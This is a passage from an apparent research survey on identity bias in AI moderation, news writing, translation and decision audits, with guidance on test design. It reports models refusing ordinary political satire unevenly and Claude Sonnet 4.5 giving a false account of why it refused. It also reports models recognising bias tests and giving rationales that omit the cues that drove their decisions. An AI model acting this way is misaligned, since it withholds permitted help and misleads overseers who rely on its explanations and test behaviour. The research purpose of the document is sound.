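Suppose users post the same sentence containing the n-word 100 times. In 80 cases a Black user is greeting a friend, and in 20 someone else is insulting a stranger. A model that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish the greetings from the insults, so a policy of removing every post would silence 80 friendly users, while keeping every post would leave up 20 insults. Perspective's scores for the n-word suggest that a system without information about the speaker and audience tends towards removal, which mostly harms the Black users the policy is supposed to protect.

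An ordinary paired test would miss this harm. A model would pass if it made the same decision for a Black author and a white one, and would appear biased if it correctly distinguished between them. For reclaimed slurs, a tester has to decide which decision is correct for each speaker before running the test.

Telling the model the speaker's identity also has problems. Platforms often don't know it, and people can lie about it. Chance and colleagues oppose inferring it because doing so would support surveillance. Members of a group can also use a slur to insult each other, and not every member accepts a reclaimed use. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur because they saw it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not trans.

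The added information can also cause the error described earlier, in which a system reacts to a group's name. An interviewee in the same study said they lost their Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" appeared in their profile.

Some useful context does not require knowing who the speaker is. In the April study, whether the slur was aimed at the writer was one of the better predictors of whether annotators would report a text. Earlier messages can also show whether a post is a joke between friends, a quotation or an attack.

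### Abuse that the system misses

A system that rarely removes acceptable posts may also miss most abuse. Hartmann and colleagues tested this with ToxiGen, a dataset that includes many hateful statements without slurs or open insults. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the acceptable statements but missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones. Google's service wrongly flagged 39.1 percent and missed 35.5 percent. Across the datasets, most services often missed hate speech about disabled people, and all five had particular trouble detecting indirect attacks on LGBTQIA+ people.

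Wang and Song found that some recent models miss hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about six other groups. Hy4 Preview missed about 9 percent of the statements about women and about 1 percent, on average, of those about the other groups, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax missed only two of the statements about women, so not all current models have this problem.

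The models' explanations also differed by group. Hy4 interpreted "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed abuse of women, Hy4 called the statement personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status in at least one version about another group.

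Some of these sentences read differently. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. But this difference can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening". The models also didn't consistently exempt personal abuse, since all four classified insults such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not solve the problem. The difference for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more abuse of immigrants after it was added. Its difference for that group rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its stated reason was the omission. A platform that lists protected groups therefore has to test how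 the model treats both the groups on the list and those left out.

Hartmann and colleagues had found that commercial services separated hateful from acceptable posts most accurately when the posts were about women. Both results can be correct. Hartmann and colleagues used different posts for each group, and the hateful posts about women may have been easier to recognise. Wang and Song changed only the group named in each sentence, which is better evidence that the label itself affects the decision. The two studies also tested different systems.

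Models can also miss abuse because they lack information about the people it concerns. For *Mod-Guide* (Das, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), researchers worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities, who supplied 132 insensitive statements and explained why they were hurtful. Such statements can belittle a religious practice or a traditional food without using a slur. GPT-4's feedback on insensitive statements was more accurate about the context when it could retrieve these explanations. The user study had only 15 participants, and how useful they found the feedback varied with their ethnicity. The tool comments on statements but does not remove them, so the study does not show how many more abusive posts a platform would catch by using it.

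## News work: summaries, headlines and the weighing of sources

A moderation system decides whether a post stays up, while a newsroom model more often rewrites a text, usually about people who didn't write it. Those people's identities are part of the news. An editor can't remove the names from a report about a trial, and sometimes nationality is the point of the story, as when a government expels another country's diplomats. Hiding identities from the model, which can work for a job application, is therefore rarely possible.

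*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) notes that major newsrooms have begun using models to write headlines or suggest alternatives. Automated drafting is older. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) mentions Lynx Insight at Reuters and Heliograf at The Washington Post, which support drafting and data-driven reporting.

| Task | Example of an unfair outcome |
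|---|---|
| Summarising | The summary leaves out an injured migrant but keeps an equally prominent local resident |
| Writing headlines | The headline gives a suspect's nationality only if the suspect is foreign |
| Translating | A female surgeon becomes a man |
| Sorting tips and letters | A tip gets a low priority because of the sender's name |
| Judging sources | The model discounts an eyewitness account because of the witness's nationality |
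| Drafting | One suspect "attacked" someone, while another "was involved in an incident" |

### Who appears in a summary

In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) ran an early paired test on realistic news. They made 20 versions of each of 683 newswire reports, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in each version were men and half were women. Seven models then summarised the versions. Four were built for summarising, and the other three were different sizes of the chat model Llama 2.

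In two widely used news collections, 62 and 74 percent of the gendered words were male, so even a faithful summary would mention men more often. The researchers therefore did not require summaries to mention men and women equally. They defined *inclusion bias* as an effect of gender on whether a person in the report also appears in the summary. They measured it by dividing one gender's odds of appearing by the other's and subtracting one, so a score of 0 means no difference.

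The seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04, so gender had almost no influence on who appeared. The test could have detected a strong bias, because one model's score rose to 0.71 when the researchers told it to focus on women. Swapping typically Black and white names also made little difference, except in one model that favoured people with Black names.

The models showed bias in what they added to their summaries. The largest Llama 2 model inserted 259 male names and 26 female names that were not in the reports. Many of these names belonged to politicians of the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, probably because the model had learned about the real events in training. Another model wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, often about appointments to powerful positions, but "first man" only once. Such wording can present a woman's promotion as unusual even when the summary includes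 the right people.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, repeated the gender test on eight newer models, using one male and one female version of each report. The inclusion scores were again low, from 0.007 for a small Llama model to 0.088 for OpenAI's o4-mini. A score of 0.088 means one gender's odds of appearing were about 9 percent higher, but it doesn't indicate which gender.

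Mekky and colleagues' results for invented people are harder to use because the score measures only how far those people are from an even split between men and women, with 0.5 as the maximum. Claude 4 had the worst score, 0.500, which they take as a sign that it struggles with invented details. But a model that invented only one person, a man, across 1,366 summaries would get the same score as a model that invented hundreds of men and no women. Readers would also need the number of invented people to judge how often a model invents them.

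Mekky and colleagues classify news summarising as a mild-harm use, partly because readers usually have other sources of information. That is reasonable for harm to readers, but a person whom a summary describes wrongly can't avoid the harm by checking other sources.

Researchers have studied nationality less than gender. *AdvSumm* (2025) uses a set of biographical articles in which researchers changed people's names to suggest another nationality and left the other details alone. If the summary gives a nationality that the article doesn't support, the model has inferred it from the name. In a crime report, the same error could lead a summary to describe a local suspect as foreign.

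A summary can also omit a person for reasons unrelated to identity. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examines which speakers are missing from summaries of European Parliament debates, and considers speaking order as well as party and language. News reports usually put the most important people first, so a model that relies on the opening paragraphs will omit whoever comes last. Steen and Markert expect that bias could be greater when a model combines several articles, because it has more to choose from. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) measures how well summaries of several articles preserve the coverage of people and organisations and the sentiment towards them, but it studies political bias rather than personal identity.

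### Summaries of personal stories

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, tested a task that resembles work on a feature article. Three small open models summarised interviews in which 154 Americans described the main chapters of their lives. The models also listed each narrator's core values. They did both tasks first with no information about the narrator's identity, and then with a sentence stating that the narrator was a Black man, Black woman, white man or white woman.

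The added sentence changed some of the values the models listed. One Llama model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models listed self-awareness or some form of growth less often for Black men, which is the most convincing result because it recurred. The 20 values, four groups and three models gave 240 comparisons, so a dozen or more could appear significant by chance.

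The researchers stated only each narrator's true identity, so differences between the groups may partly reflect differences between their stories. Presenting the same interview under different identities, such as describing a Black man's interview as a white man's, would separate the effect of the label from that of the story.

Three psychology students also read eight of the interviews in full and checked summaries that the models had written without the identity sentence. The models often left out or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and a summary of another omitted the childhood sexual abuse that a woman had discussed in depth. Nobody changed the narrators' identities in this part of the study, so the omissions can't be attributed to bias, but they are a good reason for an editor to check a summary against the transcript.

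### Headlines, labels and framing

Raman and colleagues tested how five models wrote headlines for a story in which ethnicity was central. In September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers collected reports from 14 news organisations and had the models write headlines for them, using 12 differently worded instructions.

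About 18.5 percent of the headlines gave no sign that the claim was false. The share ranged from 13.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. All five models also mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. The largest increase was 0.69, which seems to mean 69 percentage points.

In one example, a model's headline changed a group's role. In the original headline, "Springfield Haitians, other residents" were responding to the debate. The model's headline was about the controversy over Trump's claims. It mentioned Haitians only as the people the claims concerned, and no longer showed the residents who had spoken to the reporter as speakers.

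It isn't clear that the extra labels were unfair. The claim was about Haitians, and a headline without the word would have been vague. Raman and colleagues also had no comparison group. Changing "Haitian" to "Canadian" throughout the same reports would show whether the models add both labels equally often.

Labels are one form of *framing*, which means presenting facts so that one interpretation stands out. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured how often framing occurs in 15,499 summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC articles. In one example, the human summary stated that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while the model's version described a "growing scandal".

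Three OpenAI models classified each summary as framed or not framed, and the researchers adjusted the rates using 320 expert judgements. About 53 percent of the human summaries of political news were framed, and 31 percent of those about health and science. Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded these rates, and nearly all did so for politics. The benchmark does not test for identity bias, because it does not vary the identities of the people in the articles. But the results suggest that a model has considerable freedom in how it presents those people, even in a one-sentence summary.

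Some tools use a model to remove bias from a draft. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) contains instructions for rewriting crime reports that are biased against racial or religious groups. The model must keep the verified facts, paraphrase biased quotations, and describe inflammatory headlines instead of quoting them. Such rewriting can remove a needless label, but it can also hide what a police officer said, which may be the newsworthy part of the story. The instructions focus on marginalised groups, so a model might delete "Black" from the description of one suspect and leave "white" in the description of another.

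Ghosh and colleagues built a demonstration system that drafts news articles from Reddit discussions, flags biased sentences and rewrites them. The best version lowered the score from a bias detector by 91.5 percent, but a lower score doesn't show that an article treats people equally. A tool that checks one sentence at a time can't detect that an article gives one suspect's nationality and omits the other's, because each sentence may be neutral on its own.

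### Translation

Many languages require a translator to choose a gender where English does not. "The surgeon" has to be *el cirujano* or *la cirujana* in Spanish, and the clue may be a pronoun later in the sentence. Mekky and colleagues had eight models translate 2,000 English sentences into seven languages. The pronoun matched the gender stereotype for the occupation in half the sentences and contradicted it in the other half.

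All eight models were more accurate when the sentence followed the stereotype. The difference was 12 to 21 percentage points for o4-mini, depending on the language, 22 to 27 for GPT-4.1, and 39 to 57 for Llama 8B. Each test sentence stood alone and had a single clue. News articles usually repeat the person's name and pronoun, so errors should be less common in them, but a headline or photo caption may contain no more clues than a test sentence.

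### Sources, tips and home countries

A newsroom could also have a model rank tips, choose readers' letters or rate how reliable a source is. The input will often include the sender's name and country. No paired test of these tasks seems to exist. The closest evidence is the source attribution experiment with authors described as Chinese, but it measured agreement with opinions rather than whether a tip is worth pursuing.

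A language model can also confuse a source's nationality with their role. An official whose country is at war has an interest in how the war is reported, which an editor should take into account. A resident who saw a building collapse may have the same nationality but no such interest. A fair assessment would depend on what each source could know and what they stand to gain.

Other studies test how models treat countries and their leaders. In these studies, the country is the subject of the text, not a trait of its author, so the results don't show whether a model would discount a Chinese source. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate world leaders and countries from 1 to 5.

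The models showed no simple preference for their home countries. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but no higher on average than it rated other leaders. It gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan. The French model, Mistral, did not rate Emmanuel Macron higher than the other models did.

In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek an opinion of each leader, then asked the models whether they agreed with false claims. A more favourable opinion made the models agree more with flattering falsehoods, such as a story that Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi. This could affect fact-checking, but the researchers assigned the opinions, so the result doesn't show how often the models make such mistakes by default.

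A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a study in *Nature* that compared American models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 69 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Two reporters who research the same ministry in different languages could therefore start from different descriptions of it.

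### Refusing to criticise a government

A model can also refuse to help with a story. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

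On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer places. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
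| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

An editor will notice when a model refuses a request, but the model's explanation may be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, its explanation was that it would refuse for any political figure in any country. But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent of those about the other four freer places. The models may partly be avoiding subjects that are sensitive internationally. The Board's table on Taiwan seems to list some models in the wrong order. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25 percent, but according to the text, this model refused nothing. Putting the names in alphabetical order makes the table match the text,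 and the 25 percent then belongs to DeepSeek-V3.

These tests do not measure bias against an author or user. The researchers sent every request from Australia and gave no information about who was asking, so the results can't show whether a Saudi journalist would get more refusals than an Australian one. The requests were for flyers and limericks, which are closer to opinion or satire than to news reports.

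### A paired test for a newsroom

A newsroom could test its own system by giving it the same report with names and nationalities swapped. Suppose a report says that Adam Nowak, who is Polish, and Daniel Harris, who is British, face identical charges after a fight. The second version swaps their names and nationalities and changes nothing else. The newsroom then runs each version several times with its usual instructions for summaries and headlines.

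Two people score each output for three things:

- **Omissions:** whether each man appears, and whether his denial or explanation does.
- **Labels:** whether the text gives the nationality of both men, one or neither.
- **Verbs of blame:** whether a man "attacked" someone or "was involved", and whether words such as "allegedly" survive.

Before scoring, software should replace the names and nationalities with neutral markers so that the scorers don't know which version they are reading. Researchers then compare the results for the two identities in the same role. If, across 200 such reports, the headline gives the first suspect's nationality 70 times when he is Polish and 30 times when he is British, the labelling gap is 20 percentage points.

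Recent or unpublished reports are best for this test, because a model trained on coverage of an older event may restore the original names, as the Llama 2 models seem to have done. Some reports should leave nationality out, to check whether the model infers it from the name. Others should cover events where nationality is relevant, such as a deportation case.

The same method works for sources. The tester changes only a witness's nationality, then counts how often the model keeps the quotation and how often it changes "said" to "claimed". For tips, the newsroom can place the same message in the same day's inbox under different names and compare where the model ranks it.

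## How a test can create or hide a gap

Tests of the same model sometimes find opposite biases. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists audits of GPT-3.5 that found discrimination against women and ethnic minorities, and others that found discrimination in their favour. Differences in the résumés or the task can explain some of this disagreement, but the wording of the question or the order of the candidates may also create part of a gap. A model may also answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a bias test.

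### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk's benchmark contains 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The claimants' names signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated requests from 1 to 5 one at a time, ranked them in groups, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in a group.

In the ratings, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names, and Hispanic and Asian names also had small advantages. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants on average. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, which could be due to chance, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. The reversal is therefore clearest for Asian claimants, but it is small, equivalent to dropping one place in about every 15 rankings.

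How the models divided money depended on how obvious the comparison was. When the requests in a group were identical apart from the names, most models gave everyone the same amount nearly every time. When each claimant also had a different story, equal splits almost disappeared from the racial comparisons, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with identical texts understate bias, but some of the rise may be noise. As with the Indian pay figures, the averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so they include random differences, which are more likely when the amounts vary. The benchmark doesn't compare meaningless groups with each other, which would show how much of the $121 is noise.

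Other experiments also found larger gaps when models had to choose between people. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared separate yes-or-no questions about each group with forced choices between two groups. In one set of scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman in nearly 90 percent of the forced choices but treated women and men about equally in the separate questions. The difference between the formats disappeared when the text contained enough information to determine the right answer.

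The preference for women in 22 models, mentioned in the section on hiring, also came from forced choices. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) showed the models pairs of CVs, and they chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, the advantage for women was negligible overall and not significant in any single model.

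### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care). They used two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each domain, they took twelve short profiles from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues and paired each with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked groups of four. The researchers sent 40,726 requests in total, including follow-up checks.

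The researchers planned 36 comparisons, of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones and of women's names with men's, in each domain and format. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The main test, fixed in advance, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

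The ratings came closest to showing an effect. Job applications scored 0.047 points higher with Black names than with white ones (interval 0.002 to 0.092), equivalent to one extra point for one application in 21. In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074). That interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, which is too high to pass the correction because the smallest of the 36 p-values has to be below about 0.0014. In triage, the difference was practically zero.

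A small advantage for Black names in ratings is therefore more likely than none. It is in the same direction as Lukk's result and about half the size. It may depend on the models' settings. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, which they had mostly prevented in the main test, the advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) report another null result. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction across the whole study. Recommendations varied far more between models than between patient groups. For the same white male patients, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across configurations.

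### How the disguised ranking works

If a model must rank four applications that are identical except for names from four racial groups, the purpose of the test is easy to guess. A *disguised test* gives the four applicants different qualifications, so that each request resembles an ordinary ranking. The researchers then have to separate the effect of the name from that of the qualifications.

They do this by balancing the groups across many requests. The table shows a simplified version with four requests. Each number is an application's quality, from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest).

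| Request | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four requests, each racial group appears once at every quality level and once in every position. A model that ranks only by quality therefore gives every group an average rank of 2.5. If a model instead moves the Black applicant down one place in one request, the average rank for Black applicants worsens to 2.75. This shift is visible only in the average over many requests.

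Vohra and Ravikiran also ran a placebo version, in which they took all four names from the same racial group and assigned them to meaningless groups, so any gap between those groups is noise.

### Planted disparities and equivalence margins

A test that finds no gap may be too weak to detect one. To check for this, researchers can add a gap of known size, called a *planted disparity*, to the data and see whether the analysis finds it. Morla and colleagues used the same idea when they simulated a model that penalised Black women's names.

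Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings. The analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error included zero. The ranking test could therefore reliably detect moderate disparities, but not ones as small as those Lukk reported.

An *equivalence margin*, the size of effect that researchers decide before the analysis they want to rule out, is more useful for small effects. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out every effect larger than the margin. A small study usually can't rule out all of those effects.

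Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at Lukk's published effects of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking places. The hiring ratings passed narrowly, ruling out any difference between Black and white names larger than 0.084 points. The original hiring rankings were too imprecise to pass. After seeing this, Vohra and Ravikiran collected rankings for another 12,000 candidate slots, and disclosed doing so. With the extra data, the estimated difference was 0.008 places, and the test ruled out anything larger than 0.052.

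### Ties and recognised tests

When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked all four equal every time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, but never tied the applications in the disguised rankings. The instructions allowed equal ranks, and identical qualifications gave no basis for ranking one applicant above another. The ties therefore don't establish that the models treat names fairly, or that they hide a bias when they recognise a test, and they can't be used to predict how a name would affect a choice between applicants who differ.

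This weakens one of Lukk's arguments. Lukk considers equal splitting specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when claimants gave different reasons for needing help. But those reasons are relevant to who should get the money. The hobbies are a better comparison because, like the names, they should make no difference.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models recognised the tests. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what its purpose was. When the question offered a list of answers, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for every transparent request, 70 percent of the disguised rankings and 74 percent of the placebo rankings, which contained no racial comparison. The list seems to have suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89 percent of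 the transparent requests as fairness or bias tests, but only 2 percent of the disguised rankings and none of the single applications.

These rates depend on the model as well as the wording. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that a question chosen because it detects recognition well in one model can perform near chance on another.

Recognition is therefore mainly a concern for tests that put identical texts side by side, unlike the fourteen-model hiring audit, which sent each version separately.

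Recognizing a test can hide a model's bias only if it also changes the model's answer, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a different bias, in which a model's own values slant its answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced that bias in almost all the models. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

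A prompt can also change the answer just by drawing attention to gender. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, had six open models choose pronouns for people with various physical features. The models used "they" more and "he" less when prompts mentioned gender or looked more like a test. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often changed the measured bias, and sometimes reversed it.

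### Gaps that come from order or sampling

In the disguised rankings, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. These estimates are too uncertain to show that position matters more than identity, but anyone using a test that ignores position could easily mistake one effect for the other.

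The effect of order was much larger when models had to choose between two CVs. Rozado's 22 models picked the first one 63.5 percent of the time. Rozado swapped the names between the CVs, so order did not distort the comparison of men and women. If a tester had always listed the woman first, order alone could have produced a gap of 27 percentage points in favour of women.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that the order of candidates can override a model's preference between them. Order would be fairly harmless if it only decided between candidates the model considered equal. They had three older models compare résumés, and sampled many answers at a higher temperature to find which candidate each model preferred overall. In some pairs, the model had a clear preference, but its choice at temperature zero depended on the order. The models tended to favour the first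 of two strong candidates but the second of two weak ones, so testers should check for order effects at several levels of quality.

Warning the model does not seem to help. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) told GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 that the order and labels of the options were random, but the models still favoured certain positions and labels. Averaging the answers over every combination of order and label removed both effects.

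Order can also put applicants at a disadvantage outside tests. If an employer's software always lists them alphabetically, the same people benefit every time, and some surname initials are more common in one ethnic group than another.

A gap can also arise because the groups received different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested reworded instructions on a smaller sample, their sampling schedule paired Black names with weaker applications. With one new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names 3.43, which looked like strong discrimination. The same sets of applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording, so the gap was there before the wording changed. When the researchers gave every group the same applications equally often, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

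### What the null result leaves open

The five-model study tested only names, so its results may not apply to dialect, stated identity or club membership. Its prompts also contained only three to five sentences of instructions and did not describe the employer. Karvonen and Marks found gaps after adding realistic company details.

Twelve profiles per domain are few for testing yes-or-no decisions. The hiring gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2, where negative values favour white names. The interval is narrow because the names almost never changed a decision on these twelve profiles, but other profiles might be closer to a model's cutoff. In the fourteen-model audit, which used thousands of job postings, Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by about one point. The two results are compatible because, with twelve profiles and ten Black names, each model made only 120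 hiring decisions about Black applicants, so a one-point gap would amount to about one decision.

The ranking result is also narrow. Its precise bound of 0.052 places applies to Black applicants in hiring, whereas the penalty Lukk found was for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran give no equally precise bound for Asian applicants. For Black applicants in lending and triage, the smallest differences the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, both well above Lukk's 0.067.

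It is still unclear why Lukk's reversal did not recur. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that allowing ties may have mattered, since Lukk required a strict order. This is unlikely to explain the Asian penalty, because the penalty was at least as large in Lukk's disguised rankings, where models almost never tried to give tied ranks. The charity requests may matter, or the newer models may behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on their five models and got effects in the original directions, but both intervals included zero, so the rerun does not settle the question.

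### Searching for cues that the model does not mention

All these tests start with a list of cues that the researchers consider important. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that generates the list automatically. It looks for details that change a model's decision but rarely appear among the reasons the model gives. It works in five steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity. A language model reads three applications from each group and suggests details that might affect a decision, such as gender or a formal tone.
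2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it. A further model rejects details whose two versions differ in other important ways. It rejected 42 percent.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, checks whether the discordant pairs favour one version. The system starts with about 200 applications, then tests promising details on more and drops the others.
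5. Another model reads the reasoning for the discordant pairs. A detail counts as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it as a justification in no more than 30 percent of them.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The hiring task used 1,336 résumés with job descriptions. The other two tasks used artificial applications, 2,500 for loans and 1,500 for university. The table shows how many of the seven models had each unmentioned preference.

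| Task | For women | For Black or other minority applicants | Other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish skills (1) |
| Loans | 5 | 2 | Proficient English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Every unmentioned gender preference favoured women, and every unmentioned racial preference favoured minority applicants. About a third of the published confidence intervals include zero, but the researchers calculated them with a method for independent samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. McNemar's test is therefore a better way to judge whether the effects are statistically significant.

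These gaps don't contradict the five-model null result. The models that showed them are older, wrote out their reasoning, and judged far more applications, probably including more borderline ones. The tests also covered cues other than names. However, language models wrote the changed versions of the applications, and the quality check may have missed some unintended differences.

The models' written explanations are the most useful part of the study for anyone who supervises such a system. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same application under two names. The applicant had perfect grades, a computer science club, a lawn-care business and an SAT score of 1130. The model rejected Christopher Taylor, calling the score a "significant hurdle", but admitted Christina Taylor, suggesting that the score might not fully reflect her ability. In another example, Claude Sonnet 4 treated a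 janitor's stated income of $156,564 as possible fraud when the applicant was "Caucasian" and as a strength when he was "African American".

A reviewer who read only Christopher's rejection would find a relevant reason and no mention of gender. The bias shows only in comparison with Christina's version, where the model interpreted the same score differently. A single pair could still reflect ordinary variation between runs, but across 1,290 applications, Gemini admitted 4.3 percentage points more applicants in the female version. It cited gender in only about 11 percent of the pairs where the two decisions differed, so a rationale that doesn't mention gender is not evidence that the decision was fair.

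A mention of identity doesn't prove bias either. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant to a loan. The search excludes details that a model often mentions, so it found few unmentioned preferences in Grok. This result doesn't show that Grok treated the groups equally.

Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their system with planted biases by instructing a model to favour or penalise certain details, either secretly or openly. The system found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It can find only the details that its first model suggests, so a tester should add any cues they already suspect.

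### Checks for a test

- If the real system ranks applicants, test rankings as well as single ratings.
- Put each group in every position equally often.
- Give each group the same applications equally often, and check this again for every smaller sample.
- In rankings, use applications of different quality, and do not count ties between identical texts as evidence of fairness.
- Include a placebo comparison between meaningless groups.
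- Plant a disparity as small as the one the test is supposed to detect.
- Set an equivalence margin in advance, and report for each group whether the data rule out a larger gap.
- Compare the decisions on both versions, even if the written reasons look sound.

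## What reduces the effect and what does not

An organisation that finds a gap in its system can hide the identity cue from the model, tell the model to ignore it, or change the model itself. It can also change how the model scores, for example by giving it a fixed rubric.

### Removing the cue

If the model never receives the name, the name can't affect its answer. In the Japanese hiring experiment, Hoffstedde and colleagues used a filter program from OpenAI to replace every candidate's name with a placeholder. In the four models they could compare, women had scored 0.139 points higher than men on the ten-point scale. Removing the names lowered this advantage by 0.135 points.

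The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the first name. Without it they were identical, and any remaining difference was noise. The study also found that the filter missed no names and that removing them hardly changed the scores overall. But the fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42 percent of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety training. An employer that installed such a filter without testing it first could lose the evaluations of two in five applicants.

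Real résumés also contain other cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested what remains after anonymisation. They generated 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteer work and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman.

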